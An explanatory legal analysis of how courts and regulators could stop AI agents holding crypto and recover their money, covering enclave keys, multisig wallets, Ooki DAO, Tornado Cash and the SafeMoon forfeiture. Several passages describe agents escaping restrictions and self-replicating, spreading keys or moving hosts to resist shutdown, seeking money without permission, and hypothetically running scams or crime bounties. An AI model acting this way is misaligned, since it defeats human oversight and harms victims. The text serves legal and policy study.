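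### Switching off the agent and recovering the money

Suppose an agent running in an enclave has taken $1 million in ether from victims of a scam. The police find the server and unplug it. The scam stops, but the ether is still at the agent's address, and if the key existed only in the machine's memory, unplugging the server destroyed the key. In that case, the victims could win a judgment that the ether is theirs but would have no way to move it.

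If shutting down the machine made the key unrecoverable, no one could move the coins, as with the Irish drug dealer whose landlord threw away his key. This would be little better for existing victims than leaving the agent running, but much better for the people it would have cheated next. A judge might reasonably order an immediate shutdown if the agent was defrauding new people every hour, but try to preserve the machine if the agent was only holding what it had already taken.

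The key would survive if the enclave had saved it to disk. Enclaves can encrypt saved data so that only the enclave can decrypt it, so a restarted agent might get its key back. It would also run its old code again and might resume the scam. Restarting it without an internet connection would be safer, but then it couldn't send the money to the victims. Somebody would have to find a flaw in the hardware or the code, or let the agent reconnect and hope it could be persuaded to pay.

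Some designs spread control of the money over several machines. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) describes Shade agents, on the NEAR blockchain, which use several independent enclaves that must all approve a transaction. This is meant to protect the money from an attacker who breaks into one of them. If there are five enclaves, a court could freeze the money by stopping any one of them, but it would need all five to approve a transfer to take the money. If approval from any three of the five were enough, the court would have to stop three to freeze the money and get control of three to take it.

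An agent that put complete copies of its key on five machines in five countries would be hard to disable, because any one machine could keep spending after police had stopped the other four. But investigators who broke into just one machine could take everything the key controls. An agent, or a developer designing one, therefore has to give up some protection against seizure to gain protection against shutdown.

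Anyone who wants the money to remain recoverable can arrange it in advance. Marino and Juels recommend wallets that require a human signature as well as the agent's. If both signatures are always required, a court can freeze the money by ordering the human not to sign, but it can't collect if the agent doesn't sign or is switched off. A wallet that requires any two of three keys is better for creditors. The agent, the developer and an independent custodian each hold one key. The agent can spend with the developer's approval, and a court can order the developer and the custodian to move the money without the agent.

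### Whether crypto gives agents new means of harm

Marino and Juels argue that crypto lets agents do harm in ways that bank money does not. In their example, a person tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. They argue that the scheme would be unusually hard to stop because of what they call autonomy, anonymity and automaticity.

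Autonomy here means that no bank or government can simply halt the agent's transactions. If the agent avoids exchanges and other regulated firms, it can keep spending the proceeds. The smart contract could also outlast the agent, because in most cases nobody can delete one, and new victims could keep paying into it years later.

Anonymity means that investigators might find the contract but not the agent behind it, which could then launch another.

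Automaticity means that a contract pays by itself once someone meets its conditions. An agent could use such a contract to hire people who would never trust it to pay them later. The agent Lobstar Wilde has already hired people without this guarantee, paying strangers $500 each for odd tasks such as sitting at the Lincoln Memorial for half an hour without a phone. But someone hired to commit a crime would want more assurance than someone doing a harmless stunt.

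Automatic payment also makes switching an agent off less useful. Suppose the agent has locked $200,000 in a contract that will pay whoever publishes a hospital's patient records. Unplugging the agent's server doesn't cancel the offer. A court would need someone with the power to withdraw the money or close the contract, and the agent may have written the contract so that nobody has that power.

Marino and Juels concede that identity checks at off-ramps, stablecoin freezes and the public ledger would make these harms milder. The "escape hatches" in some smart contracts, which let someone intervene after launch, would do the same. Several of their proposed safeguards, including spending limits and switches for disabling contracts that agents create, build on such controls.

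They also consider the objection that these are old crypto crimes with a new perpetrator. They reply that agents can operate at a far larger scale than people, make mistakes of their own and pursue money as a step towards some other goal. That is a fair answer about how much harm agents could do, but it is less convincing about recovering the money, because a human who hides his key well presents the same technical problem. But a judge can jail a human until he gives up the key, and there is no equivalent for software.

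In each of the mishaps that Marino and Juels cite, someone still had some control over the agent. Pash could restart Lobstar Wilde, AIXBT's team could move its keys, and Alibaba's researchers controlled the servers on which ROME ran. In the first two cases, the money went to a human. The three cases are good evidence that agents can lose money irreversibly or seek it without permission. The argument that a court couldn't take an agent's money rests mainly on the design of systems such as TEE_HEE.

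### Unstoppable autonomous agents

Allen and colleagues use the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for AI agents that nobody can shut down and that may have crypto wallets, social media accounts and other tools. They say one could arise if someone launched it deliberately, perhaps to do harm, or if an agent built to provide a service escaped its restrictions and copied itself elsewhere.

The survey, published in August 2026, finds that the necessary abilities are developing quickly. It cites evidence that existing models can make a working copy of themselves on the same machine. It also reports tests in which older models could not complete the whole process of copying themselves onto outside computers. Those models could rent servers and write programs that spread, but had particular trouble with identity checks. Because of the models' age, these tests are weak evidence about what the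 best agents can do now.

Some agents may not need to pass an identity check. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), which imagines agents that keep operating after their owners die, describes services that sell access to AI models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account. It also describes Spore.fun, an experiment with agents that ran in enclaves, had their own wallets and paid for their own use of AI models, "with no human able to reach in and stop them".

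That description is true of the inside of an enclave but too strong for the agent as a whole, because every enclave is part of a machine whose owner can turn it off. An agent becomes hard to stop only if it can move to another host faster than investigators can find the current one, or if it already has copies in places where courts won't help. It must also keep earning enough to pay its hosts.

Even an agent with unchangeable rules can depend heavily on one person. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* describes a Solana agent that can act only if the blockchain is working and the agent's wallet has money. The agent also needs a proof of each step, which the operator's computer produces, and a signature confirming the data it receives, which requires a key that the operator controls. The operator can therefore halt the agent at any time by withholding the proof or the signature. The paper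 also acknowledges that an operator who has the agent's own key can act as the agent. In that case, a court could order the operator to make the payment.

Allen and colleagues see a legal difficulty as well as a technical one. Guidance from the US Treasury in 2013 treated businesses that exchange or administer cryptocurrency as money transmitters, but not people who merely use it. An agent that has its own key and pays other agents directly may never deal with a money transmitter.

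American authorities therefore tend to look for an operator. According to the survey, it is unclear who that is when an agent pays for, launches and runs services on somebody's behalf but no human directs the transactions. A court could consider who pays for the server, who can change the code and who receives the profits. For the Solana agent, these facts would identify a person who could stop it. If a developer had launched an agent in an enclave, given up every power over it and left it to pay its own hosts, they might identify only the developer. She could be liable for the agent she had released, but she would be unable to hand over the coins, even under threat of prison.

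## Suing and sanctioning software: Ooki DAO and Tornado Cash

When nobody can hand over an agent's coins, a regulator may try to act against the software itself. American authorities tried something close to this twice in 2022. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and similar bets on prices, sued Ooki DAO, which ran a trading platform. The CFTC won because people voted on how the platform worked. The Treasury put Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts, on its sanctions list, but lost on appeal because nobody could change or own the main contracts it had listed. Humans built and used both systems, and neither was an AI agent.

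### From a company to a DAO

Ooki DAO's platform began under an ordinary company, bZeroX LLC, founded by Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner. From 2019 the company ran software on the Ethereum blockchain that let anyone with a wallet bet on crypto prices with borrowed money. Its administrator keys let it rewrite the smart contracts, suspend trading and move the funds inside them. This account comes from *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took the CFTC's allegations as true because the DAO never contested them.

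In August 2021 the company transferred control to a DAO, whose token holders could then vote on how to use the keys. Customers kept making the same trades and paying the same kind of fees, which now went into the DAO's treasury. According to the CFTC, the founders believed the change would protect the platform from regulators.

Using a DAO didn't protect Ooki DAO's founders, who settled with the CFTC for $250,000, according to Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO With Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem*. In September 2022 the CFTC also sued the DAO itself, which had neither registered as an exchange nor checked its customers' identities.

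### Why the court found a defendant

The Commodity Exchange Act applies to any "person", which it defines to include associations. Nobody had registered Ooki DAO as a company, so the CFTC argued that it was an unincorporated association, a category that may also include a neighbourhood sports club that never filed any papers.

California's definition requires two or more persons joined by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose, according to Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment*. The court found that the token holders had such a purpose in governing the DAO, even though the CFTC alleged that its founders had created it to evade the law.

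Under the CFTC's definition, anyone who had voted was a member of the DAO. Judge William Orrick suggested that holding a token might be enough to make someone a member, because the only reason he had heard for holding one was to be able to vote. That reasoning is doubtful, since many people buy such tokens to resell them. Kramer Levin adds that Orrick was deciding whether the CFTC could serve the DAO with legal papers, so his remark may not settle who has to pay the DAO's debts.

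The definition would not cover an AI agent working alone, or two agents that vote with each other, because neither arrangement includes two persons. If 60 agents and 40 people held a DAO's tokens, a court could treat the 40 people, and anyone the agents voted on behalf of, as the association's members. If agents held every token and voted on nobody's behalf, the court would have to look for members among the people who set up the DAO, and it might not find any who still took part.

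### Legal papers in a chat box

A plaintiff must serve the defendant, which means delivering the court papers in a way the law accepts. Ooki DAO had no mailing address (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2023), so on 22 September 2022 the CFTC submitted the papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. On 3 October, Judge Orrick (2022) approved this method and ruled that the CFTC had already served the DAO.

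Four crypto organisations and companies objected. One of them, the DeFi Education Fund, described a pop-up box that invited visitors to "Ask us anything, or share your feedback" without indicating who would read the message. Orrick then ordered the CFTC to serve two token holders as well, because the agency turned out to know who they were, according to Baker McKenzie's *Service of Process on a DAO* (2022).

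In December the judge confirmed that the CFTC had served the DAO properly and that the DAO actually knew about the case. He also let the CFTC sue the organisation without suing its token holders, calling this "a litigation strategy the CFTC is permitted to make", as Morgan Lewis' *Court OKs CFTC's Service of Process Through Online Forum, Chat Box* (2022) reports.

Many AI agents would be easier to contact than Ooki DAO was, because they have social media accounts and answer their messages. But sending papers to an agent does not make it a defendant. Service through the chat box worked because the court had found a group of people behind the website. If a single developer ran an agent and had disappeared, a plaintiff could ask to serve her through the agent's account, but would need evidence that she still read its messages.

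### What the judgment could collect

Nobody appeared in court for Ooki DAO. Orrick called this a "strategic decision", but Kramer Levin doubts that the token holders had a common strategy. Anyone who came forward would have had to pay for the defence and been identifiable as a member. Jason Civalleri, a lawyer at the crypto investment firm Grayscale, gives a similar explanation in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*.

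On 8 June 2023 Orrick entered a default judgment. He imposed the maximum penalty of $214,514 for each of three violations, $643,542 in all, and permanently banned the DAO from running an unregistered exchange and from trading commodity interests.

He also ordered the DAO to take down the pages that offered the illegal trades. Since the DAO was unlikely to obey, the judgment of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also required any American web host or domain registrar that received notice of it to do the same. This order could work well against an AI agent that depends on a website, because a hosting company has its own reasons to obey a court. It would do less against an agent that trades directly on a blockchain. Kramer Levin notes that skilled users could still reach Ooki DAO's smart contracts with other software.

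It is unclear whether the CFTC ever collected any of the penalty. According to Kramer Levin, an unverified website put the DAO's treasury at more than $3 million, several times the penalty. But the CFTC needed someone with the treasury's keys to transfer the money, and Kramer Levin thought the keyholders probably lived outside the United States and would not pay voluntarily.

The CFTC's alternative was to pursue the token holders. California law can make members of an unincorporated association liable for a judgment that the association does not pay. In theory, someone who voted once with $50 worth of tokens could owe the whole $643,542. In another case over the same DAO, customers who had lost crypto in a hack sued its founders and some token holders. A federal court in San Diego let the suit go ahead on the theory that the token holders were partners, each liable for the entire loss. The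 ruling, which Proskauer discusses, did not decide whether the token holders were liable.

A default judgment is also a weak precedent, because no defendant tested the CFTC's facts. The court's reasoning about control is still useful. The token holders had real power because they could vote to use the administrator keys to change the platform and move its funds. If an agent's backers can vote to replace its program or withdraw its money, they are in much the same position, whatever they call the arrangement. Allen and colleagues repeat a common complaint that many crypto projects are "decentralized in name only". In such projects, investigators may well find people who can use the keys.

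### How Tornado Cash works

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a system that hides where crypto came from. Suppose Alice and 99 other people each deposit 100 ether into the same smart contract, called a pool, and each receive a secret password. When Alice later uses hers to withdraw 100 ether to a new address, the pool sends it automatically. Anyone watching the blockchain can see the withdrawal but can't tell which of the 100 depositors made it.

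Tornado Cash's developers, who included Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev, uploaded the first contracts in 2019. At first they could change the pools. In 2020 more than 1,100 people took part in a "trusted setup ceremony", after which at least 20 contracts, including the pools, were permanently unchangeable. Nobody could remove them or decide who used them.

The developers then created a DAO and a token, TORN. TORN holders could vote on optional features but not on the pools. One optional feature was a registry of relayers. These intermediaries pay the network's fee for a withdrawal so that Alice doesn't have to send traceable ether to her new address first. The registry collected a fee from most relayed withdrawals and passed it to holders who had locked up their TORN. Those holders could therefore earn money from Tornado Cash without controlling the pools.

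Some Tornado Cash users had ordinary reasons for wanting privacy. Tyler Almeida, for example, wanted to donate to Ukraine without Russian hackers tracing the gift to him. But the Lazarus Group, hackers linked to North Korea, also used it to launder stolen crypto. On 8 August 2022 the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) added the website and 37 smart contracts to its sanctions list. In November it replaced that listing with one covering 53 Ethereum addresses.

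Americans could no longer use the pools, and those who already had ether in them needed a licence to withdraw it. OFAC did not claim that North Korea owned or controlled the software.

### Why the Fifth Circuit said no

Six users sued the Treasury in a case named after one of them, Joseph Van Loon. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". The Treasury therefore had to show that there was a foreign person, that the smart contracts were property, and that the person had an interest in them.

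Treasury's argument succeeded at first. In *Van Loon v. Department of Treasury* (2023), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas accepted that Tornado Cash was an entity, that its smart contracts were property, and that the DAO had an interest in them because it profited from them. He compared a smart contract to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone who puts in money.

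Three appeal judges reversed that decision on 26 November 2024 in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. Judge Don Willett (2024) held that property must be "capable of being owned". He relied on dictionaries from around the time Congress passed the law, and on the principle that an owner can normally keep other people out. Nobody could keep anyone out of the pools, and even the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their ether while the sanctions were in force.

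OFAC's regulations define property to include contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever". Willett answered that everything on OFAC's list is something a person can own, and that the pools would not qualify as contracts or services anyway. A contract needs at least two parties, but a user of a pool deals only with software. The owner of a vending machine can restock or unplug it, but Tornado Cash could not unplug a pool. He considered the pool a tool that people use to perform a service, rather than a service itself.

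The ruling does not exempt all software from sanctions. Willett accepted that people may own a smart contract they can still change or disconnect. He did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an entity or whether it had an interest in the contracts. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* concludes that the reasoning would not seem to apply where a DAO keeps control. Ooki DAO's contracts, which token holders could rewrite, would probably count as property under Willett's test. The decision binds only federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

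Willett's argument about access is more convincing than his argument about control. A gold ring at the bottom of the sea is still property although nobody can pick it up, so loss of control alone can't be enough to stop a thing being property. A pool, unlike the ring, is permanently open to everyone, so an owner would have nothing to sell and no way to keep a stranger from using it.

On 21 March 2025 the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list. This went further than the appeal required, because the removal also covered contracts that people could still change. The Treasury kept its separate sanctions on Semenov, who, as a person, can own property. It argued that the removal made the lawsuit moot, but the district judge disagreed because the Treasury could list Tornado Cash again. In April he declared the designation unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it.

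### The case against Roman Storm

Prosecutors in New York charged Storm and Semenov in 2023, while the sanctions were still in force. Storm stood trial in 2025 on charges of conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. On 6 August the jury convicted him of the licensing charge, which carries up to five years in prison, but could not agree on the other two. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction, and in 2026 prosecutors asked to retry him on the undecided charges.

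Storm's main defence is that he never had custody of anyone's ether and could not stop a criminal from using the pools. Prosecutors concentrated on what the developers ran and earned, including the website through which most people reached the pools. That approach is compatible with *Van Loon*, where Willett held that the Treasury couldn't treat the pools as somebody's property. His holding doesn't settle whether a person broke the law by building a business around them.

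The government gained a useful precedent in September 2026, when the D.C. Circuit upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who operated another mixer, Bitcoin Fog. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, the court found a sufficient link between his conduct and Washington, where prosecutors had brought the case, and accepted the forensic evidence connecting him to the service. The precedent helps less on the central dispute in Storm's case, because Bitcoin Fog took custody of its customers' bitcoin and its operator could therefore have refused a withdrawal.

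Storm's prosecution shows that developers can face prison for software they can no longer change. A court could also take what they had earned from the project if they could still transfer it, but neither penalty would move the ether that other people had deposited in the pools.

### The contract and the coins inside it

*Van Loon* was about the pools' code, and the ether inside a pool is a separate asset. If Alice deposits 100 ether, she can withdraw it with her password and sell it, so her right to the ether is something a person can own. Willett remarked that nobody can control the ether deposited in the pools, but he was explaining why a pool has no operator to make a contract with, and he did not hold that depositors lose their property.

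The Treasury can therefore still sanction the Lazarus Group and block the group's interest in any ether it has deposited in the pool. Americans could not legally deal in that ether, but anyone with the right password could still withdraw it.

In August 2022, the stablecoin issuer Circle froze roughly $75,000 of its token USDC at the sanctioned addresses. The pools kept running, but the USDC inside them could not move. Circle had no such power over the ether. The contract could not be changed in either case, so whether the coins could be frozen depended on who had issued them.

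Digital Bytes' *Rome's 2000-year-old answer to AI liability* explains that under English law, a digital asset can be the object of property rights even if it fits neither of the two traditional categories of personal property. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 confirms this but doesn't specify who is responsible when an AI transfers the asset. Digital Bytes adds that keeping an agent's money in a separate wallet doesn't by itself determine what authority the agent has or who is liable for what it does.

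### An agent's wallet has a key

An ordinary crypto wallet differs from a Tornado Cash pool because only a holder of the private key can spend from it. Suppose an AI agent holds 500 ether in such a wallet and its developer has a copy of the key. She can spend the ether and keep everyone else from spending it, so it is plainly property under Willett's test, and a court can give her orders.

The harder case is an agent that created its key in a secure enclave, so that no human has the key. A lawyer opposing sanctions might argue that the ether in the agent's wallet resembles the Tornado Cash pools. The Tornado Cash developers could once have owned their contracts but then gave up all control, and the agent's developer has done the same with the wallet.

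The argument is weak because the wallet excludes everyone but the agent, whereas the pools are open to everyone. The agent can also send the ether to a person, who could then own it, but nobody could receive a pool. Courts don't treat coins as ownerless merely because a key is missing. The Irish state won forfeiture of a drug dealer's bitcoin even though it could not move the coins.

Sanctions could also fail because the 1977 act requires a foreign country or national to have an interest in the property. If a sanctioned Russian developer is entitled to the agent's profits, the Treasury can block the ether. If the developer is American, the act is poorly suited to the case, even though she is easy to find. If the agent earned the ether for nobody, there may be no foreign interest, since an agent is not a national of any country. Prosecutors can avoid this problem by bringing a case against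 the coins, if they can link the coins to a crime.

An agent could also lock its ether in an unchangeable smart contract, such as the one that offers a reward for a hospital's patient records. As with a Tornado Cash pool, nobody could alter or withdraw the contract's code. The ether inside would be harder to classify than Alice's deposit, because nobody would have a password or a right to the money until someone met the contract's condition. A court would probably still treat the ether as property, because it would belong to somebody once the contract paid out. But a court order would have no effect on the contract, so police would do better to watch for the payment and pursue whoever received it.

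Some agents, like the one on Solana, run partly on unchangeable programs. The Treasury might be unable to sanction those programs in Texas, for the same reason it lost over the pools. But the Solana agent's operator can still halt it, which makes him much more like the owner of the vending machine. A regulator could proceed against him without deciding whether anyone owns the code.

### An incentive to give up control

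Together the two cases give developers a reason to give up control completely. If Ooki DAO's founders had discarded the administrator keys in 2021 instead of handing them to token holders, the CFTC would have found it much harder to show that anyone ran the platform afterwards. It could still have pursued the founders for their earlier conduct, as it did. People who profit from software without controlling it are less clearly protected. TORN holders could not change the Tornado Cash pools, but the Fifth Circuit left open whether their DAO was an entity that the Treasury could sanction.

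Developers who discard their keys also lose the ability to repair bugs, recover stolen money or stop the software from doing harm, and customers may trust it less as a result. For most commercial agents, these drawbacks probably outweigh the benefit of being harder to sanction, but losing trust matters less for an agent built for fraud because it has fewer customers to lose.

Congress could close the gap in the sanctions law, and Willett wrote that fixing a statute's "blind spots" is Congress's job. A new law could let the Treasury forbid dealings with a listed address whether or not anyone owns what is there. Exchanges, stablecoin issuers and hosting companies would have to obey it. But Kramer Levin thinks stopping the code itself would probably require an international effort to make the computers that run the blockchain reject transactions with particular addresses, and that this might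 be impossible in practice.

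## Forfeiting coins whose holder is never identified: the SafeMoon case

The Treasury's sanctions on Tornado Cash failed because nobody could own its main contracts. Civil forfeiture works better when the owner is missing, because the government sues the asset itself and anyone who wants it must come forward. In 2025 federal prosecutors in Virginia used this procedure to recover more than $680,000 of crypto that a trading bot had taken from SafeMoon, a crypto company based in Utah, without identifying the bot's operator or the person who planned the original attack. As far as anyone knows, the bot was a conventional trading program, and its operator bargained over the money afterwards. The case is therefore closer to one involving an AI agent with an unknown developer than to one involving an agent with no human behind it.

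### How a bot took SafeMoon's money

SafeMoon sold its own token and kept a liquidity pool, a reserve of crypto that let people trade the token for other coins. A smart contract ran the pool, and its programmers had mistakenly let anyone "burn", or destroy, the SafeMoon tokens in it. On 28 March 2023 somebody tried to exploit the mistake, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States returns over $680,000 in stolen cryptocurrency using civil asset forfeiture*.

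A hypothetical pool shows why burning tokens could be profitable. The pool holds 1 million tokens and $10,000, and it sets prices by a common formula that keeps the product of the two balances constant in each trade. An attacker who sold it 100,000 tokens would receive about $909. If he first burned 990,000 of the pool's tokens, the formula would set a higher price per token, and the same sale would bring him about $9,091.

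The attacker never got his profit because a front-running bot traded before him. Transactions wait briefly in public before a blockchain processes them. A front-running bot scans the waiting transactions, simulates each one to see whether it would make money, and gets its own trade in first. The bot in this case made the attacker's transaction fail and sent the profits of its own trade, more than $8.5 million, to an account its operator controlled. Such bots have to act within seconds, so the operator probably learned only afterwards that the bot had targeted SafeMoon.

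Within a few hours the operator contacted SafeMoon, claiming to have prevented an attack. He offered to return the crypto but threatened to keep all of it unless he got a share. SafeMoon let him keep 20%, or roughly $1.7 million.

On 15 May the FBI seized $680,467.92 and 480.996 BNB, another cryptocurrency, from accounts at the exchange OKX. BNB then traded at around $310, so the seizure was worth about $830,000 in total. The U.S. Department of Justice says this was about half of the operator's share, which is plausible given that total. The department does not report recovering the other half.

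It also doesn't give the names on the OKX accounts or explain how the crypto got there. An exchange account can usually be traced to a person, but the customer may have used false identity documents or somebody else's account. OKX's control of the coins was enough for the seizure.

SafeMoon's American company filed for bankruptcy on 14 December 2023, and a trustee, Ellen Ostrow, had taken charge of its property by the time prosecutors went to court. She owed her duties to the creditors and had no earlier connection with the managers, according to Scott+Scott's *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement and Release* (2025), an agreement between her and SafeMoon's investors. Her independence mattered because a jury convicted SafeMoon's former chief executive, Braden John Karony, of fraud and money-laundering conspiracies in May 2025.

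Ostrow settled with the government, and Judge Patricia Giles ordered the seized funds sent to Ostrow under the settlement. In September 2025, Ostrow agreed to set aside an estimated $12 million of the company's cash, before legal fees and subject to claims with higher priority, for people who had bought its token.

### A case against the coins

The first step in a civil forfeiture is to show probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to link the asset to a crime. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. 4,992,845.06 USDT Virtual Currency* (2025), a North Carolina case, provides an example. Fraudsters had drawn two victims into online romances and persuaded them to invest through a fake exchange. In a sworn declaration, an FBI agent traced the victims' money through a series of wallets to nine held in self-custody.

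A judge then issued a seizure warrant. The FBI did not need the private keys to those nine wallets, because Tether, which issues USDT, transferred the tokens out of them. The tokens ended up in a wallet controlled by the US Marshals Service. An AI agent holding the only copy of a wallet's key would have lost its USDT the same way, but kept any bitcoin.

Prosecutors then file a complaint that names the property as the defendant, which in the North Carolina case was the USDT. The complaint must describe the property, cite the law that allows forfeiture and give enough facts to support a reasonable belief that the government could win at trial. The North Carolina complaint alleged that the tokens were the proceeds of fraud and that they had been involved in money laundering. The money laundering ground can also cover legitimate money that someone has mixed with stolen money to disguise the stolen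 part. The court clerk issues a warrant to "arrest" the property, a term that comes from cases against ships.

The government must also try to notify possible owners. In April 2025 prosecutors wrote a letter that began "Dear Owner of Cryptocurrency Wallet", followed by the nine addresses, and gave the owner 35 days to file a claim. When the government cannot identify an owner, it usually publishes a notice on forfeiture.gov for 30 days in a row, and the owner generally has 60 days from the first day of publication to file a claim.

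The attempt to notify account holders does not have to succeed. In *United States v. Twenty-Four Cryptocurrency Accounts*, according to Skadden, prosecutors emailed or wrote to every account holder they could identify, tried again when messages were returned, and published a notice online. The court accepted these efforts and forfeited all 24 accounts by default.

Anyone who responds must identify themselves, describe their interest in the property and sign the claim under penalty of perjury. Prosecutors can challenge the claimant's standing by questioning whether that interest is real. If the claim survives, the government must prove that the property was more likely than not linked to a crime. Even then, the claimant may keep the property by proving they were an innocent owner.

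If nobody files a claim, the government can win by default. The clerk records that no one has responded, and then the judge decides whether to give judgment. In *United States of America v. Cryptocurrency Described Below in Paragraph Three* (2024), in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Georgia, prosecutors sued about 29,000 USDT and 9.9 bitcoin on 2 February. No one claimed them, and by early June the United States had clear title, which it could pass to a buyer. *Order on Motion for Entry of Default* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska, bound everyone "who might ever claim" an interest in the property.

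In the SafeMoon case, the Department of Justice stressed that the procedure had required the government to meet its burden of proof. Formally it did, but a burden of proof is a weak safeguard when nobody contests the evidence. Ostrow had a strong incentive to agree that the coins were stolen, since she stood to receive them.

The bot's operator might have argued that the contract let anyone burn tokens and that SafeMoon had agreed to his 20%. The first argument has some support. In May 2025 a New York judge overturned the fraud convictions of Avraham Eisenberg, who had drained the crypto trading platform Mango Markets, partly because prosecutors had not proved that he made a false statement to it. The operator's threat to keep everything made his position much weaker, and he would have had to identify himself to make either argument.

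Forfeiture may not fully compensate victims. As the National Association of Attorneys General explains, federal rules limit victims who petition for a share of forfeited property to the value of their loss when it occurred. A victim who lost $40,000 of bitcoin would receive at most $40,000, even if the coins had since tripled in value. A victim who can prove she still owns the coins may therefore do better to file a claim in the forfeiture case than to petition afterwards.

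### Why an agent could not file a claim

The federal statute lets "any person claiming an interest" in seized property file a claim. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it probably could not file one even if it received the notice, understood it and wrote a reply. It also could not meaningfully sign a claim under penalty of perjury.

No court appears to have ruled on a claim by an AI agent, so this is an inference. The nearest comparison may be *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), in which an animal-rights group sued over photographs that a monkey had taken of itself. The appeals court accepted that an animal could have a real dispute for a federal court to decide, but held that the Copyright Act did not authorise animals to sue. A judge could similarly hold that the forfeiture statute does not authorise software to make a claim, without deciding whether an agent has any interests.

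A human or company with its own interest in the coins could still file a claim. In the Alaskan case, *United States of America v. Virtual Currency Assets Seized From*, claimant Kiran Arora recovered some of the crypto the government had taken from a Binance US account. A firm that holds money for others may also come forward. In another Virginia forfeiture, the U.S. Department of Justice settled with a foreign bank that owned the account from which agents had seized the funds, and the bank agreed to the forfeiture of $7 million.

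An agent that works through an LLC would therefore have a better chance than one with only a wallet. The LLC could claim its own coins, though it would need a lawyer, and a human to sign for it. A foundation such as Truth Terminal's could file a claim too.

An agent without a company could pay somebody to pose as the owner. Prosecutors can send a claimant written questions about who he is and how he is connected to the property, and an impostor who lied in his answers would risk prison. But judges have to be careful about dismissing claims because of bad answers. One trial judge struck out a man's claim to $1,106,775 that the authorities had seized from a vehicle he was driving, because his answers were allegedly inadequate. A federal appeals court revived the claim in June 2026, according to Mealey's *En Banc 9th Circuit Reverses Discovery Sanction That Ended Civil Forfeiture Case* (2026).

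### When software commits the theft

Forfeiture does not require an identified owner. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Crime and Forfeiture* (2023) explains that it exists only where a statute allows it, and that the property must be related to a criminal offence. In the SafeMoon case, prosecutors could point to the person who tried to drain the pool and the person who threatened to keep the money, both of whom had apparently acted deliberately.

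An AI agent that a developer has told to trade profitably might, by itself, find a flaw like SafeMoon's, take $8.5 million and demand 20% for returning the rest. If the developer neither planned nor expected the theft, her lawyer could argue that nobody had the intent that fraud and extortion require, so there is nothing to forfeit. Alleging money laundering instead would not easily avoid this argument, because laundering normally requires proceeds from another crime.

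The argument would be weaker if the developer learned of the theft and let the agent carry on. If no one filed a claim to the coins, no one would be there to raise the argument, and a judge reading a complaint about a multimillion-dollar theft might not ask whose intent was behind it. The gap in the law may therefore matter most when a well-funded company is defending the agent's coins.

The victim of such a theft would not need to prove a crime to get the money back, because even someone who takes another person's property by honest mistake has to return it. SafeMoon could have asked a civil court to declare that it still owned the coins. But a private company cannot obtain a federal seizure warrant, and it would have to find a defendant or sue in a country such as England, whose courts accept cases against "persons unknown".

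### Coins outside the court's control

If the bot's operator had kept the SafeMoon coins in his own wallet as bitcoin or BNB, prosecutors might have won the same judgment but collected nothing.

In some American courts, prosecutors might not even have won the judgment. Since 1992 a federal statute has let them bring a forfeiture case over property abroad in a district where some of the crime took place. They used it against money held at a bank in Liechtenstein by Younes Nasri, a Canadian living in Dubai whom they had charged in a drug conspiracy. In October 2024 a divided appeals panel held that a court must first have actual or constructive control of foreign property. The Ninth Circuit (2025) withdrew that opinion the following September.

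A year later the panel, again divided, reached much the same result. *In Rem Jurisdiction in Civil Asset Forfeiture Cases* describes the ruling of 2 September 2026 as a major constitutional limit based on the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. Law360's *Split 9th Circ. Curbs Foreign Asset Forfeiture Without Control* reports that a court must have at least constructive control. It might have such control if, for example, a foreign government had frozen the account and promised to respect the American judgment.

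Virginia falls under a different appeals court, the Fourth Circuit. A judge in Virginia had granted forfeiture by default over assets in New Zealand and Hong Kong, and the claimants argued on appeal that he lacked enough control over the property to decide who owned it. The Fourth Circuit rejected the argument. The law firm Perkins Coie lists the Fourth Circuit among several courts that have not required control.

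For bitcoin held by an AI agent, the result could depend on where prosecutors sue. If the agent's only key were on a server in Singapore, a California court would have to decide whether the bitcoin was abroad and, if so, whether anyone had secured it for the court. No established rule determines where a bitcoin is located. A Virginia court could probably go ahead if part of the crime had happened there, but its judgment would not make the agent release the coins.

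### Lawfully earned coins with no owner

Forfeiture would not apply to money that an agent had earned honestly. Suppose an agent has saved $300,000 from three years of translating documents, some at an exchange and some in a wallet that only it can use, and nobody knows who launched it. No American or English court appears to have decided who owns such savings, so the analysis below applies rules made for humans and companies.

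A court would probably look for a human owner first. If a developer had built the agent and set it to work, the earnings would most naturally belong to her, just as the coins in a vending machine belong to the machine's owner. If she had died, the savings would pass to her heirs or, if she had none, to the state or the Crown. The customers would have a weak claim because they had received their translations.

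She might instead have publicly renounced the money to make the agent independent. American common law treats property as abandoned when its owner gives it up on purpose, and the first person who takes possession intending to keep it becomes the new owner. An agent is not a person, so it could not become the owner even if it had full control of the wallet. A stranger who obtained the key might become the owner, which would give people a reason to attack independent agents, although computer-crime law could still punish them for how they obtained it.

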